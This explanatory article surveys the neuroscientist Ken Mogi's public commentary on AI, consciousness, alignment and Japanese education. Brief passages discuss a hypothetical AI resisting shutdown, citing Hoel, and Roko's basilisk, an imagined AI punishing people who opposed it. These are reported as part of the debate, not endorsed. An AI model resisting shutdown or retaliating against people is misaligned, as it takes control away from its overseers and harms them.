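# Ken Mogi's role in Japanese public discussion of artificial intelligence

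## Who is Ken Mogi, and how does he reach the Japanese public?

Ken Mogi (茂木健一郎, born in Tokyo on 20 October 1962) is a Japanese neuroscientist, author and broadcaster. He is a senior researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL) and a visiting professor at the University of Tokyo. He became well known in Japan in the 2000s by writing and talking about the brain for general audiences, and has since taken up artificial intelligence (AI) as a subject. Because he comes to AI from the study of consciousness, he asks whether a machine can feel anything and what happens to people's sense of purpose when machines do more of their work.

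Mogi took a degree in science at the University of Tokyo in 1985 and another in law in 1987, then moved to biophysics and received his doctorate in 1992 for a mathematical model of muscle contraction. He turned to brain research afterwards. ISEA Archives' *Ken Mogi*, a biography from a 2008 symposium on electronic art, places him first at Riken, a Japanese research institute, and then at the University of Cambridge. By 2002 he was at Sony CSL. Closer To Truth's *Ken Mogi*, a profile from an interview series on science and philosophy, adds a visiting post at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and a weekly course on the brain and art at the Tokyo National University of Fine Arts and Music. Both biographies also credit him as the "conceptor" of a "Qualia movement" inside Sony Corporation, so his favourite technical term was used in the company outside the laboratory.

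Mogi says his mission is to solve "the so-called mind-brain problem", which is how physical nerve cells give rise to a mind. In *Creativity and the brain*, Tokoro and Mogi call this a holy grail for the whole of science. His present laboratory opened at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences in April 2022, and its research themes include body image, one-shot learning, neuromarketing and consciousness. Mogi Lab also states on its home page that it believes the brain has capacities beyond anything AI systems can achieve, which is a starting assumption of its research rather than a finding.

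### Qualia, and why people ask him about AI

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Mogi has been explaining the word to lay audiences for more than twenty years, usually with everyday examples. In *よいひとになるために* ("To Become a Good Person"), he addressed people who work with newborns in medicine and nursing, and used the red of an apple and the coldness of water, which he supposed babies feel from birth. He told them that the brain, with its hundred billion nerve cells, is complicated but still matter, and that it is not obvious why a mind should arise in matter at all. The biologist Keiko Nakamura, in a note to *Is the human brain special?* (Mogi and Nakamura, 2002) written after a conversation with him, described him as looking for what makes a rose's red different from a traffic signal's. An instrument can measure the light from both, but not what it is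 like to see them.

Some people regard qualia as the most striking feature of experience, while others doubt or deny that they matter. Mogi studied this disagreement in *Cognitive factors correlating with the metacognition of the phenomenal properties of experience* (2013), which compared people's awareness of their own qualia, and their belief in free will, with their general habits of thought. Awareness of qualia varied more from person to person than belief in free will did. It also rose with age, which he took as a hint that people keep learning to notice their experience. The study doesn't show which side is right, but it helps to explain why people arguing about machine consciousness so often fail to understand each other, since they may differ in how much they notice in themselves.

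Until recently, anything that could hold a conversation was a person, and presumably had qualia, or felt experience. Now a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language, can hold one too. Mogi has spent his career on felt experience, so it is natural to ask him whether such a system feels anything. He and Tokoro also have a more technical interest in AI. An AI system learns by optimising an evaluation function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and recent systems do this extremely well. Tokoro and Mogi argue that evaluation in the brain is spread over many parts and has many sides, and they go on to ask how a brain develops a personality.

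In Sony CSL's *Believing in Human Value, Unraveling the Science of Consciousness*, an interview from December 2025, Mogi says that AI does not have qualia at present and that they exist only in the human brain. Taken literally, this also denies qualia to other animals, which he may not have intended. His claim about AI fits poorly with his remark in the same interview that the science of consciousness is "incredibly difficult to unravel". If nobody yet knows how nerve cells produce qualia, nobody has a test that would show a machine lacks them.

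### Television

In January 2006 Mogi began presenting プロフェッショナル 仕事の流儀 (*The Professionals*) on the general television channel of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. The programme profiles people at the top of their trades, covering how they work, how they get their ideas, how much trial and error their success took, and where they will go next. NHK's *The Professionals*, a catalogue entry for a thirteen-episode English edition, lists a robot researcher, Yoshiyuki Sankai, alongside a crane operator and a vegetable farmer. Mogi was still the host in 2008, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Ken Mogi* (2008) gave that job as much weight as his research when introducing him to a foreign audience.

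The work made him an interviewer of experts, many of them company heads, and it brought invitations from outside science. MURC's *脳から考える経営* (2022) ("Management from the Brain") shows how this happened. The consultancy's journal was preparing an issue on a new Japanese style of management for the year 2020, and its editor deliberately looked for somebody who was not a management specialist, in the hope of suggestions that specialists would not make. The editor chose Mogi and reminded readers of the NHK programme. (The date is misleading: the introduction speaks of him as the current presenter, so the conversation is probably a good deal older than 2022.)

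He speaks about AI in much the same capacity, as a scientist who studies brains and does not build AI systems. Organisations that invite him get the view of someone in a neighbouring field whom the public already recognises. He became familiar by presenting a television programme about skilled work, long before chatbots were a public topic. His regular place on a national channel is good evidence of prominence, but it does not show how many people watched, much less that viewers later adopted his views on AI.

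### Books

Mogi has published more than fifty books, most of them in Japanese, on brain science as well as philosophy, history, art, education and language. *Brain and Imagination* (脳と仮想) won the Hideo Kobayashi award in 2005, and *From Here, to Everywhere* (今ここからすべての場所へ) won the Takeo Kuwabara award in 2008. He was producing books at a high pace even before his television years. In July 2005, editors at two large Tokyo publishers, Chikuma Shobo and Gentosha, were each working on a book of his.

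University entrance examinations have frequently used passages from Mogi's books. Candidates who did not choose to read him have therefore had to read him closely, which gives him an audience among young Japanese people that book sales don't measure.

Mogi's most successful book abroad, *IKIGAI*, is in English. It is about the Japanese idea of what makes a life worth living, and it first came out in Britain in 2017. He followed it with *The Way of Nagomi* and *Think Like a Stoic*. In the Sony interview he calls *IKIGAI* a global bestseller but gives no sales figure. Its success abroad has also helped him in Japan. When Hitachi, the industrial group, put him in conversation with one of its executive vice-presidents, the moderator introduced him as a brain scientist who had lately been researching the alignment of AI and the brain, and as the author of a book that was selling all over the world,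 and the first question was about the book. In AI research, alignment means making systems pursue what people intend and value.

### Two diaries and a Twitter account

Mogi was writing an English blog, *Qualia Journal*, by October 2004. That month, Mogi (2004) linked to his "Declaration of Qualia Fundamentalism", an essay first printed in the magazine *AXIS*, and later wrote about attending a neuroscience conference in San Diego. He thought the conference was so large that nobody could know what was going on in the whole field. He also kept a diary in Japanese on the Cocolog blogging service.

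Mogi (2005) argued that language opens minds to one another but shuts out everyone who does not speak it. He thought Japanese nationalists could say what they said in the media because they said it in Japanese, where no outsider would challenge them. He compared this to boasting about the family at a family gathering and called it "domestication of discourse". For this reason he chose to write in both Japanese and English, "hoping something would happen in my brain to appease the situation", though he did not conclude that everybody should write in English.

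The argument applies to his own statements on AI. He reaches more people in Japan when he speaks in Japanese, but specialists anywhere can correct what he publishes in English.

The diary entries are short and start from whatever happened that day, with a scientific idea worked in. One from July 2005 describes the conductor Seiji Ozawa rehearsing Brahms. Mogi treats conducting as an "ill-posed problem", one where the available information doesn't determine a single right answer, because an orchestra has far too many variables for one person to control. Ozawa first put what he heard into words, asking the violins for more outgoing "vowels", and then translated this into an instruction to press harder with the bow. The instructions didn't explain everything, since somebody close to the orchestra had told Mogi that the sound changed the moment Ozawa stepped up. Mogi concluded that the players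 were supplying the rest themselves. A reader with no interest in neuroscience could enjoy the entry and learn a little about the subject.

In February 2010, Mogi announced on the blog *Qualia Journal* that he was starting a series in English on Twitter, now X, under the account name kenmogi. It opened with translations of famous Japanese sayings, including "Life is all about saying goodbye". He posted that line on Twitter without explanation, but on the blog he discussed what the translation keeps, what it loses, and what the English adds, which was the part that interested him. Mogi Lab also advises prospective graduate students to contact him by e-mail or X, warns that he sometimes overlooks messages, and tells them not to be discouraged.

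### Lectures and local appearances

Mogi lectures to very different audiences and changes his opening to suit them. At a seminar on character design in September 2005, he began with maids in cat's ears (Mogi, 2005, *Qualia, Memory, Communication, Problem of Creativity of Character Recognition*). He described *moe*, the affection that fans feel for such characters, as a case of qualia. He spoke at a TED conference in March 2012. By 2019 he was opening with AI. *人工知能の時代に思い描く人間の未来* ("Imagining the Human Future in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), his lecture at Soka University on 23 May of that year, started with online videos of a delivery drone and a driverless car (Mogi, 2019). He taught a special course at the University of Tokyo on seven Tuesdays in the spring and summer of 2024.

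Local government has also given Mogi a platform. Ota City, one of the wards of Tokyo, led one of its publications with an interview with him about differences between the sexes. The accompanying profile noted that he had become head of Yakushima Ozora High School in 2021. Mogi called talk of "female brains" and "male brains" nonsense, saying that individuals differ far more than the sexes do, and cited Ada Lovelace, often described as the first programmer, among his examples. He was using his authority as a brain scientist to address a social question, which is also what many of his hosts want him to do on AI.

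### One question in three formats

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Mogi has compared AI with the conscious brain in a journal article, an interview for his employer and a magazine essay. His view is broadly the same in all three, but he emphasises different points in each.

Mogi's most exact work is a journal article, *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy* (Mogi, 2024). It was submitted to *Frontiers in Psychology* on 2 January 2024 and published in May, after review by researchers at Uppsala University and ShanghaiTech University. "Conscious supremacy" is the hypothesis that only a conscious system can carry out certain computations in practical time and with practical resources. The claim could fail if someone named such a computation and an unconscious machine then did it within those limits.

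Mogi spoke to Kei Fukuda for the interview at Sony CSL's Kyoto site on 19 December 2025, and Sony CSL announced it on 27 March in *‘Worldview’ by Ken Mogi is now available* (2026). He no longer uses the term "conscious supremacy", and instead marvels at how little energy the brain needs while the chips that run AI consume more and more. The comparison of efficiency is fair, but by itself it has no bearing on consciousness, since a chip would not begin to feel anything just by using less energy. Mogi would rather see AI extend people's abilities than replace them, and he warns of an "ikigai risk", the danger that AI strips people of their sense that life is worth living. His own *ikigai*, he says, is watching a butterfly fly, and he adds cheerfully that other people look at a butterfly and feel nothing.

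In his essay *The Dawkins delusion*, Mogi replied to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had suggested in the online magazine *UnHerd* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, might be conscious. Mogi called this "quite an interesting take" but disagreed. He argued that intelligence and fluent language do not reveal consciousness, and that Dawkins's conversations with Claude showed how little the science of consciousness had advanced in several decades. For Mogi, the real magic lay in the way AI handles language. This position is more cautious than his flat statement to Sony that AI has no qualia. If a machine's language cannot show whether it is conscious, that denial needs some other support.

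The audiences also differ by language. Mogi wrote the article and the essay for readers of English, and IAI's *Ken Mogi*, the author page that accompanies the essay, lists his posts at Sony and the University of Tokyo but omits the NHK programme. Jonathan Katz translated the Sony interview into English. Mogi talks most about purpose and least about computation in that interview, in large part because Sony asks researchers in the series what one thing they would like to accomplish for the future of humanity.

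## What does he tell people about AI, consciousness and risk?

Mogi's main argument about AI starts from the fact that large language models can talk, although many researchers assume they have no awareness at all. People normally talk only while they are awake and aware, apart from cases such as sleep-talking and hypnosis, so Mogi asks what consciousness contributes. In his 2024 journal article, he treats this as a question about computation, asking what a conscious brain can work out that an unconscious system cannot. He sets aside what philosophers call the hard problem, such as why red looks like anything.

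Mogi uses elimination to narrow down which human computations might involve consciousness. He starts with all the computations that people perform, then removes everything that some AI system, A₁, can do, everything that a second system, A₂, can do, and so on. The remaining set, X = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ)ᶜ, shrinks as AI improves, and chess, shogi and go are no longer in it. Mogi admits that people may be raising the bar to protect their pride, but he thinks the exercise still helps to show where to look. However, a task's place in X doesn't establish that it involves consciousness. Mogi allows that the brain may do some of these tasks unconsciously, and a task could also stay in X only because nobody has yet built a machine for it.

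### Conscious supremacy

Mogi took the name from quantum supremacy. A quantum computer cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute eventually, and its advantage lies in time. Shor's algorithm, for example, lets a quantum computer find the prime factors of a large number in a time that grows as a polynomial in the number of digits, while the best known methods for ordinary computers slow down much faster. (Mogi writes that the time is polynomial in the number itself. This slip hides the advantage, because simply trying one divisor after another already achieves that.)

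Conscious supremacy, like quantum supremacy, is a claim about practical limits, but it concerns consciousness instead of quantum hardware. For an animal, a computation is practical if one brain can finish it soon enough to matter. Mogi suggests that consciousness evolved partly because it makes some computations practical. His position is more modest than that of the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that consciousness goes beyond what any algorithm can do. Mogi's claim covers only what computers can compute in principle, and his analogy does not require quantum effects in the brain.

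He looks for candidates by comparing what people do with and without awareness. Learning a skill usually takes conscious effort, while a practised skill runs largely by itself. His candidates are therefore flexible attention, coping with new contexts, choosing and deciding, combining many senses into one picture, and acting through a body. He leaves out fluent speech because it involves too much for anyone to supervise consciously. The psychologist Max Velmans, whom he cites, noted that the tongue may change shape twelve times a second and that a minute of talk involves at least ten thousand events in nerves and muscles. If much of speaking is an unconscious skill, it is less surprising that a machine can learn it from text.

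Mogi points to the binding problem as a possible mechanism. Different circuits in the brain handle colour and shape, so someone who sees a yellow Volkswagen Beetle among other cars has to match the right colour to the right shape, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively. He compares this with factoring. The comparison is loose because anyone can inspect Shor's factoring algorithm, while Mogi has no algorithm for binding and no estimate of how much longer an unconscious system would need. He says he has not yet identified any computation unique to consciousness.

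### The brain as a noisy machine

Mogi returned to the term in *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy* (2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and gave it a more physical basis. The paper starts from the unreliability of nerve cells. Their firing varies a great deal, and the activity of any one cell is lost in the noise a few connections away. Mogi compares this to the most energetic cosmic rays, which lose energy on the way and so cannot show us the distant universe. Yet the redness of red seems perfectly steady. He thinks consciousness may have evolved partly to get reliable results from unreliable cells.

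Mogi proposes two ways the brain could correct errors. It could spread each perceived feature over many connected cells, so that no single cell's errors matter much. It could also sort messy, continuous activity into distinct kinds, much as a nerve cell either fires or does not, and these kinds would be qualia. Quantum engineers similarly spread information over many entangled particles and convert continuous errors into discrete ones. Mogi had already suggested "conscious error correction" in 2024, while calling any link with the quantum version speculative. Conscious experience lets people store particular events, tied to a time and place, and in the newer paper he argues that this helps them learn new things without overwriting old ones, which artificial neural networks often fail to do.

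This gives consciousness a specific function, which is a merit. But nobody supposes that quantum error correction, his own comparison, is conscious, and ordinary telephones correct errors too. Resistance to noise alone therefore cannot be a sign of consciousness, and Mogi would have to show that the brain's way of achieving it needs experience. He also raises two criticisms himself: his scheme may add nothing to the existing mathematics of nerve cells, and computation alone does not explain qualia. He grants that the mechanism remains unclear.

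### Could anyone prove him wrong?

A fair test of conscious supremacy would need a named task, a limit on time and energy, and a way to tell whether the machine is conscious. Mogi supplies none of these, and the lack of the last is the most serious problem. If a machine passed, one observer could conclude that the task never required consciousness, and another that the machine had become conscious. Mogi starts by assuming that AI is unconscious, but he also writes that its possible consciousness may need considering as systems approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. This leaves both conclusions open to him, so no test result could count against his claim.

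The 2026 version is easier to test. Engineers could run an AI system on parts as unreliable as nerve cells and compare its accuracy and energy use with a brain's. Psychologists could give people the same noisy task with images they consciously see and with images shown too briefly to notice. If people did equally well with both, the result would count against Mogi's idea.

Mogi's most concrete example is driving. In a 2019 lecture at Soka University, he was too optimistic, telling students that Waymo, the company behind the driverless car in his video, was creating a system in which accidents would not happen at all. In a 2024 article, he listed difficulties including split-second judgments, unpredictable human drivers and moral dilemmas, and wrote that fully self-driving cars without conscious human intervention "might turn out to be impossible". This was too pessimistic, as Waymo was already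 carrying paying passengers without a driver when the article appeared. Its cars can ask remote staff for advice, which a defender of Mogi might call conscious intervention, but the cars make the split-second judgments alone.

Other items on his list also look weaker. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires choosing an approach and changing it when it fails. Many models also work with images and sound. His point about self-knowledge looks stronger. In 2024 he observed that people can usually judge how far to trust their own statements, and that AI had no established method for doing the same. Leading models still guess when they lack the answer, some far more often than others.

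Mogi has since conceded a good deal. In the noise paper he introduces "cognitive supremacy", where AI outperforms people at the demanding mental work associated with a high IQ, and mentions protein folding and mathematical proof. He sees no clear reason why this should require consciousness. That concession was sensible, as AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On his English blog that February, Mogi (2026), in *I do not have any intentions to delegate my agency*, cautiously forecast that judgments and choices would remain human "for the time being", whereas the journal article had looked for a lasting boundary.

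### The functionalist objection

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so anything that does the same job has the same state. The chapter *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* takes a similar approach, dividing consciousness into two kinds of information processing. One makes selected information available throughout the brain, and the other monitors the brain's own computations, which gives a person a feeling of certainty or error. Engineers could try to build both. If consciousness consists only of these two processes, a machine with both would be conscious, and Mogi could no longer treat consciousness as something that brains have and AI lacks.

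His best reply to the functionalist begins by accepting that an ordinary computer might be able to simulate conscious computing. He can then agree that function matters and still insist that the resources and time required matter too. The brain works with noisy parts, uses little power, and produces results in time to be useful. A machine that performed the same functions a million times more slowly might satisfy a functionalist philosopher, but it would be too slow to survive long in the wild.

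The reply is coherent, but it may be a bigger concession than Mogi wants to make. Computation takes fewer resources as hardware improves, so an argument based on resources gives no lasting reason to think that machines will stay unconscious. If a machine did match the brain within the same limits, his own theory would support calling it conscious.

### Richard Dawkins and "Claudia"

Dawkins came to the same puzzle from evolution, asking what natural selection favoured consciousness for if Claude is unconscious and still converses this well. Mogi notes that Dawkins, who named his Claude "Claudia", formally left open whether it was conscious, although the tone of his article clearly leaned towards yes. A Google engineer had earlier made a similar public claim about that company's AI. Mogi had already answered the evolutionary question with conscious supremacy, arguing that consciousness was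 worth having because it made certain computations fast enough to use.

His objection to judging consciousness by language is sound. Among people, conversation is an excellent sign of consciousness, and Mogi wrote in 2024 that, on the accepted view of the human mind, abilities such as passing a Turing test would be sufficient for it. But a language model learns from text that conscious people wrote, so it would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Schwitzgebel (2025) devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* to this kind of reasoning, which he calls "the mimicry argument". Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, uses a more extreme example, an astronomically large table with a stored reply for every possible input. Such a table could seem intelligent while only looking up entries. The example shows that good conversation doesn't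 establish consciousness, but it doesn't prove that Claude feels nothing, because far more goes on inside a language model than inside a table.

Mogi laments the slow progress of the modern study of consciousness, which he dates to work that included papers by Francis Crick and Christof Koch in the 1990s. He says that on the timetable of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very fast progress, the question of machine consciousness needs a tangible answer within a few years. Hoel's account of the field supports Mogi's complaint, since it describes hundreds of theories and no consensus. The latest attempt to combine the theories puts the probability of AI consciousness anywhere from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Mogi's own idea, conscious supremacy, is no better established than its rivals, so his complaint applies to it too.

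### Who should do the conscious work?

In 2024 Mogi argued that, for the sake of alignment, AI should do the work that needs no consciousness and leave the rest to people, acting as an extension of the brain's unconscious processes. He thought that expecting AI to take on the conscious part would "significantly disrupt AI safety", and that building artificial consciousness might not be an effective route to alignment. He added that keeping AI unconscious would not guarantee good behaviour, which would also depend on its developers. This caution is needed because a system that feels nothing can still pursue a harmful goal skilfully. Developers also cannot follow his advice until someone identifies which tasks require consciousness.

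Hoel goes further and wants engineers to design AI that no credible theory would count as conscious. He argues that an AI with good reason to believe it felt nothing would have no self-centred moral ground for resisting shutdown. Mogi has moved the other way, and by 2026 he hoped that the study of noise would help researchers develop artificial consciousness. He expected such systems to be more flexible and creative. In the same paper he still recommends the old division of labour, which is hard to combine with this hope because a machine with conscious supremacy could take over the work he reserves for people.

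He also wants developers to reduce the "ikigai risk" that he described to Sony. Developers often adjust a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare its answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. The usual aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the user's request, y is the model's answer, and r is a score that estimates how much people would like that answer. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model, π, moves away from its earlier version, π₀. β sets the penalty's weight. Mogi would include *ikigai* in r, so that a model scored better when it preserved or strengthened people's sense of purpose.

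The idea is attractive, but it would make a score for *ikigai* into a target, and Mogi himself cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He also describes *ikigai* as typically independent of explicit rewards. In addition, the people who rate answers usually judge them one at a time, so they might miss a loss of purpose that takes months to appear.

His most surprising suggestion comes from child psychology. A small child in an unfamiliar room tends to seek out a parent when worried, and explores more freely because the parent is there. Mogi imagines a superintelligent AI playing the parent's role, as a secure base for humanity in an uncertain world. He presents this as the best scenario, and it assumes that someone has already solved alignment, because a parent has to be reliable to serve as a secure base. The scenario also differs from his own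 habits. On his blog he says he uses language models mainly to discuss science and technology and has no intention of delegating his agency to them.

### Moloch and the basilisk

In an essay for IAI, *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*, Mogi treats the race to build AI as a danger. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Writers on technology use the name for competition in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. For example, two companies might both prefer to test their AI for another year, but neither waits because each fears that the other will release first. The essay's introduction gives addictive social media and nuclear arsenals as further examples. Mogi asks whether AI will leave people well-off, equal and empowered, and warns against driving at full speed into a wall or off a cliff.

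According to his subtitle, the way out is "attention is all you need". This is a specialist joke, borrowed from the title of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Attention is a natural remedy for Mogi, since flexible attention heads his list of things that consciousness may do best, and he urges readers to watch where they are going. Watching helps people who have not noticed the race, but it does much less for the two companies in the example, which already understand their position and need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

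Mogi spoke about AI risk more lightly at Soka University in 2019. While discussing women in technology, he told the students that the singer Grimes and the businessman Elon Musk had separately thought of the same pun, "Rococo Basilisk". To explain the pun, he described Roko's basilisk as a thought experiment in which AI gains the power to change the past, then goes back and harms the people who opposed its development.

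A user called Roko posted the original version in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In it, a future superintelligence might punish people who had known that it could exist and had not helped to create it. It would act in its own time, without any time travel, perhaps by punishing simulated copies of those people. The threat would affect the present only because people today could foresee it. The weak point is that once the AI exists, punishing people gains it nothing, because the past is fixed. Roko's argument therefore needs an unusual theory of rational choice, under which the AI carries out the threat because people expected it to.

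Mogi's version removes this problem, along with most of the interest, because an AI that can rewrite history has an obvious motive for attacking its opponents, as in many films. His AI also goes after only those who stood in its way, while Roko's threatens anyone who hears of it and fails to help, which would have included the students in the lecture hall. Mogi's version did no harm as an explanation of a celebrity joke, but a student who took it as an account of AI risk would have learned the wrong argument.

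### The singularity, for two audiences

Mogi offers Japanese readers more practical advice in a 224-page book that Tokuma Shoten published in March 2025. Japan Book Bank's *Human Brain Is Capable of What AI Is Not*, a catalogue entry for foreign publishers, describes the book as tips for surviving the age of AI. The book recommends five human strengths: asking questions, vocabulary, judgment, the ability to doubt, and intelligence. Judgment and doubt fit his research well. Vocabulary is an odd choice, since language models handle words well. A year later he was ready to concede intelligence to machines, though the Japanese word may be narrower than the English one.

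The catalogue also states that "the singularity is imminent", referring to a predicted point after which AI outstrips human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. This is sales copy and may not be Mogi's own wording. In his noise paper, Mogi is more sceptical about one version of the idea. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects swarms of molecular machines to help bring about the singularity. Mogi, who wrote his doctorate on muscle, objects that molecules in a cell work under constant random jostling, where most of the information they carry is quickly lost. Muscles contract efficiently under those conditions, and he thinks Kurzweil's machines would be difficult to build until engineers understand how. He is much less sceptical about AI on ordinary chips, and in the same paper he writes that people in the future would need superintelligent AI to look after them.

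## What does he say AI demands of Japanese schools and institutions?

Mogi wants Japanese schools to stop ranking pupils by exam marks and to let them attempt hard things, even if they fail. He made this case to students in a 2019 lecture at Soka University, three and a half years before ChatGPT came out. AI is in the lecture's title but takes up little of the lecture, and almost none of what he said about education depends on it. He discussed delivery drones, driverless cars and an April Fool's film in which dogs and cats drive, then moved on to rockets, pop music, a child composer and a high-school choir.

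### The red ocean

His main target was the *hensachi*, the standardised score that ranks Japanese applicants and the schools and universities they apply to. If a candidate scores x on a test where the average mark is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

hensachi = 50 + 10 × (x − μ) / σ

An average candidate gets a hensachi of 50, and one who is a standard deviation above average gets 60. Cram schools publish the hensachi that applicants need for each university course, so families can compare the country's universities on a single scale.

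Mogi called this a "red ocean", a business strategy term for a crowded market where rivals fight over the same customers, as opposed to a "blue ocean", which nobody has entered yet. The hensachi formula supports the comparison. If every candidate in Japan studied harder and gained ten marks, the average would also rise by ten, and nobody's hensachi would change. The candidates would benefit from knowing more, but their ranking would stay the same. Mogi told the students that nothing new comes out of a red ocean, and that bright Japanese people stay in it because they pick projects that look clever.

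Mogi wanted the students to expect to fail often if they went where nobody had been. He said that X, Google's research arm, promoted the person in charge of Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, after it flopped, because the company had learned from the failure. He also showed SpaceX's own film of its rocket boosters crashing. Then he asked a student for his goal in life. The student answered "world peace", and Mogi said that Elon Musk would have given him ten years to achieve it.

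This is good advice for a company with money to lose, but an eighteen-year-old who loses a year has less to fall back on. Mogi did not say who in Japan should bear such losses. He also drew his examples from those who succeeded. SpaceX could make a cheerful film of its crashes because its boosters later landed, while companies that closed after their crashes don't release such films.

### His models

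Mogi's examples of better education were mostly American. He said that millions of American children are homeschooled, and he praised Alma Deutscher, an English girl who composed an opera at the age of ten without going to school. To illustrate drama teaching, he showed a scene from the television series *Glee* and a performance at the 2018 Tony Awards by pupils from Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. The pupils sang a few months after a gunman killed 17 people at their school, and their drama teacher won the theatre education prize that year. Mogi stressed that the singers had no special training.

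Parents can learn very little from a prodigy's opera about what homeschooling would do for their own child. The choir is a better example because its members were ordinary pupils, but a school could teach drama and still set exams. Mogi has since had a chance to try something closer to his ideas. Two years after the lecture, he became head of Yakushima Ozora High School, a correspondence school whose pupils do much of their work away from a classroom.

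Only one part of Mogi's case depends on AI. He said that AI was developing towards concentration, memory and calculation, while the human brain had evolved in another direction. The frontal lobes let an angry person smile, and he told the students that people expect this control of emotion to matter more and more, even more than intelligence. He called it "emotional labour". The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced that term in 1983 for jobs such as a flight attendant's, and she was worried about what smiling for a living does to people, whereas Mogi used it in career advice.

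The advice has aged badly in one respect, because a chatbot has no temper to control and never tires of rude customers. An employer who only wants the appearance of friendliness can get it from a machine. Mogi would have to argue that customers care whether there is any feeling behind it. Some surely do, in a hospice or a nursery, but people calling a help desk may just want a refund.

### Three claims that need correcting

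Mogi said that American universities have no hensachi and no ranking. He was right about hensachi but wrong about rankings, since the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American universities since the 1980s and they compete hard to climb its list. He could have made his point by saying that American applicants have no single exam score that determines where they can go.

Mogi described Minerva University as having students but no teachers of its own. He said it finds the best person in the world for each subject, perhaps a famous artist for composition, and has that person lecture online. Minerva in fact employs its own professors, who teach small live seminars by video and do little lecturing. Mogi called the university the ultimate in active learning, which fits these seminars better than the lectures he described. He also said it admits 1 per cent of applicants, close to the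 published rate of between 1 and 2 per cent in those years. But Minerva charges no application fee, which brings in more applicants and makes the rate a poor guide to how hard it is to get in.

Mogi's third claim was that the psychologist Charles Spearman had shown that intelligence is the power to concentrate. Spearman found in 1904 that pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, and he inferred a general ability behind all of them. Later psychologists have linked that ability to the control of attention, so Mogi's claim resembles a respectable modern hypothesis, but it isn't what Spearman found. Spearman's actual finding is awkward for Mogi, because if marks in different subjects are correlated, an exam score reflects more than the facts a candidate has memorised.

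His remarks on the coding school 42 and on Harvard are more accurate. The school teaches programming free of charge, and Harvard turns away some applicants with higher marks than some it accepts.

### An older complaint

Mogi was criticizing Japanese institutions before he connected that criticism to AI. In 2005 he complained that the Japanese media talk only to their own side, where outsiders can't answer. Before the Soka lecture he also took part in a discussion that the magazine *Voice* printed in its April issue as *「しでかす人」を生む教育を* (2019) ("Education for People Who Pull Off Something Big"). There he objected to a television programme in which the comedian Sanma Akashiya jokes with students of the University of Tokyo (Todai), though he admitted that he had never watched it and was going by the newspaper listings. Mogi, a Todai graduate himself, thought it wasn't "cool" to treat people as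 special merely for getting in.

The argument about AI in that discussion came from Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. He said that computers and AI had already surpassed people in knowledge, while Japanese schools still crammed pupils with knowledge to get them into universities with a high hensachi. He also blamed this habit for weak economic growth, saying that people who rose through exams and deference now hold the important posts.

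Kurokawa also said that of the runners who have won the Boston or New York marathon, 70 per cent won once, 15 per cent twice and 5 per cent four times, and that the best exam candidates show no such curve. The comparison doesn't work, because counts of rare victories nearly always fall off like this, whereas an exam has a maximum mark, which bunches the best candidates together. He could fairly have concluded that exams are bad at distinguishing exceptional candidates from very good ones.

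By 2026 this was a common opinion. Kashiwamura (2025), in *AIはIQ130超え、教育は「人間力」へ舵を切れるか？* ("AI Passes IQ 130: Can Education Turn Towards Human Strengths?"), wrote for a life insurer's research institute that entrance exams favour memory, speed and logic, which are close to what AI does best. He thought schools knew this but could not escape the pressure to get pupils through the next exam. Aikawa (2026), in *【AI→｢高偏差値の価値｣は大暴落】*, wrote that the value of a high hensachi had crashed. Both writers argue from what AI can do, while Mogi started from his objections to the ranking, so his case did not need evidence from AI, and he gave none at Soka.

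### How AI did in the exams

Mogi could have used results from "Can a Robot Get into the University of Tokyo?", a project that the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo began in 2011. The institute's newsletter, *NII Today* (2013), gave 2021 as the target for passing. On a national mock exam in 2015, the system beat the average by nearly 30 marks in world history and in two mathematics papers. Arai reported in *AIが大学入試を突破する時代に求められる人材育成* ("Training People for an Age When AI Passes University Entrance Exams") that this result gave the system at least an 80 per cent chance of a place at 474 of Japan's 750 universities.

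Noriko Arai, the mathematician who led the project, wanted to find out what AI could not do. According to *The Limits of AI*, an article on Nippon.com, the robot never qualified for Todai but reached a hensachi above 57, which put it in the top fifth of final-year pupils. It did so without understanding the questions. This was public knowledge when Mogi spoke at Soka, and it would have supported his argument better than the choir did. If a machine that understands nothing can outscore four pupils in five, either the exam requires too little understanding or many pupils are also answering without it.

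At first, chatbots still failed some exam questions. In *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について* ("On the Effects of Generative AI on Education"), Arai (2024) showed the education ministry a chatbot's answer to a history question from the University of Tokyo's 2022 exam, which the marker had given zero. The essay got every century wrong. It said Babur conquered Turkestan in the thirteenth century, but he conquered northern India in the sixteenth.

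Two years later, ChatGPT scored high enough to come top in the entrance exams of both Todai and Kyoto University, after failing all of them in 2024. In *ChatGPTが東大に首席合格した日* ("The Day ChatGPT Came Top at Todai"), Nagakura (2026) concluded that being good at answers had become worthless, just as fast mental arithmetic did with the calculator, and invited readers to a seminar on asking questions.

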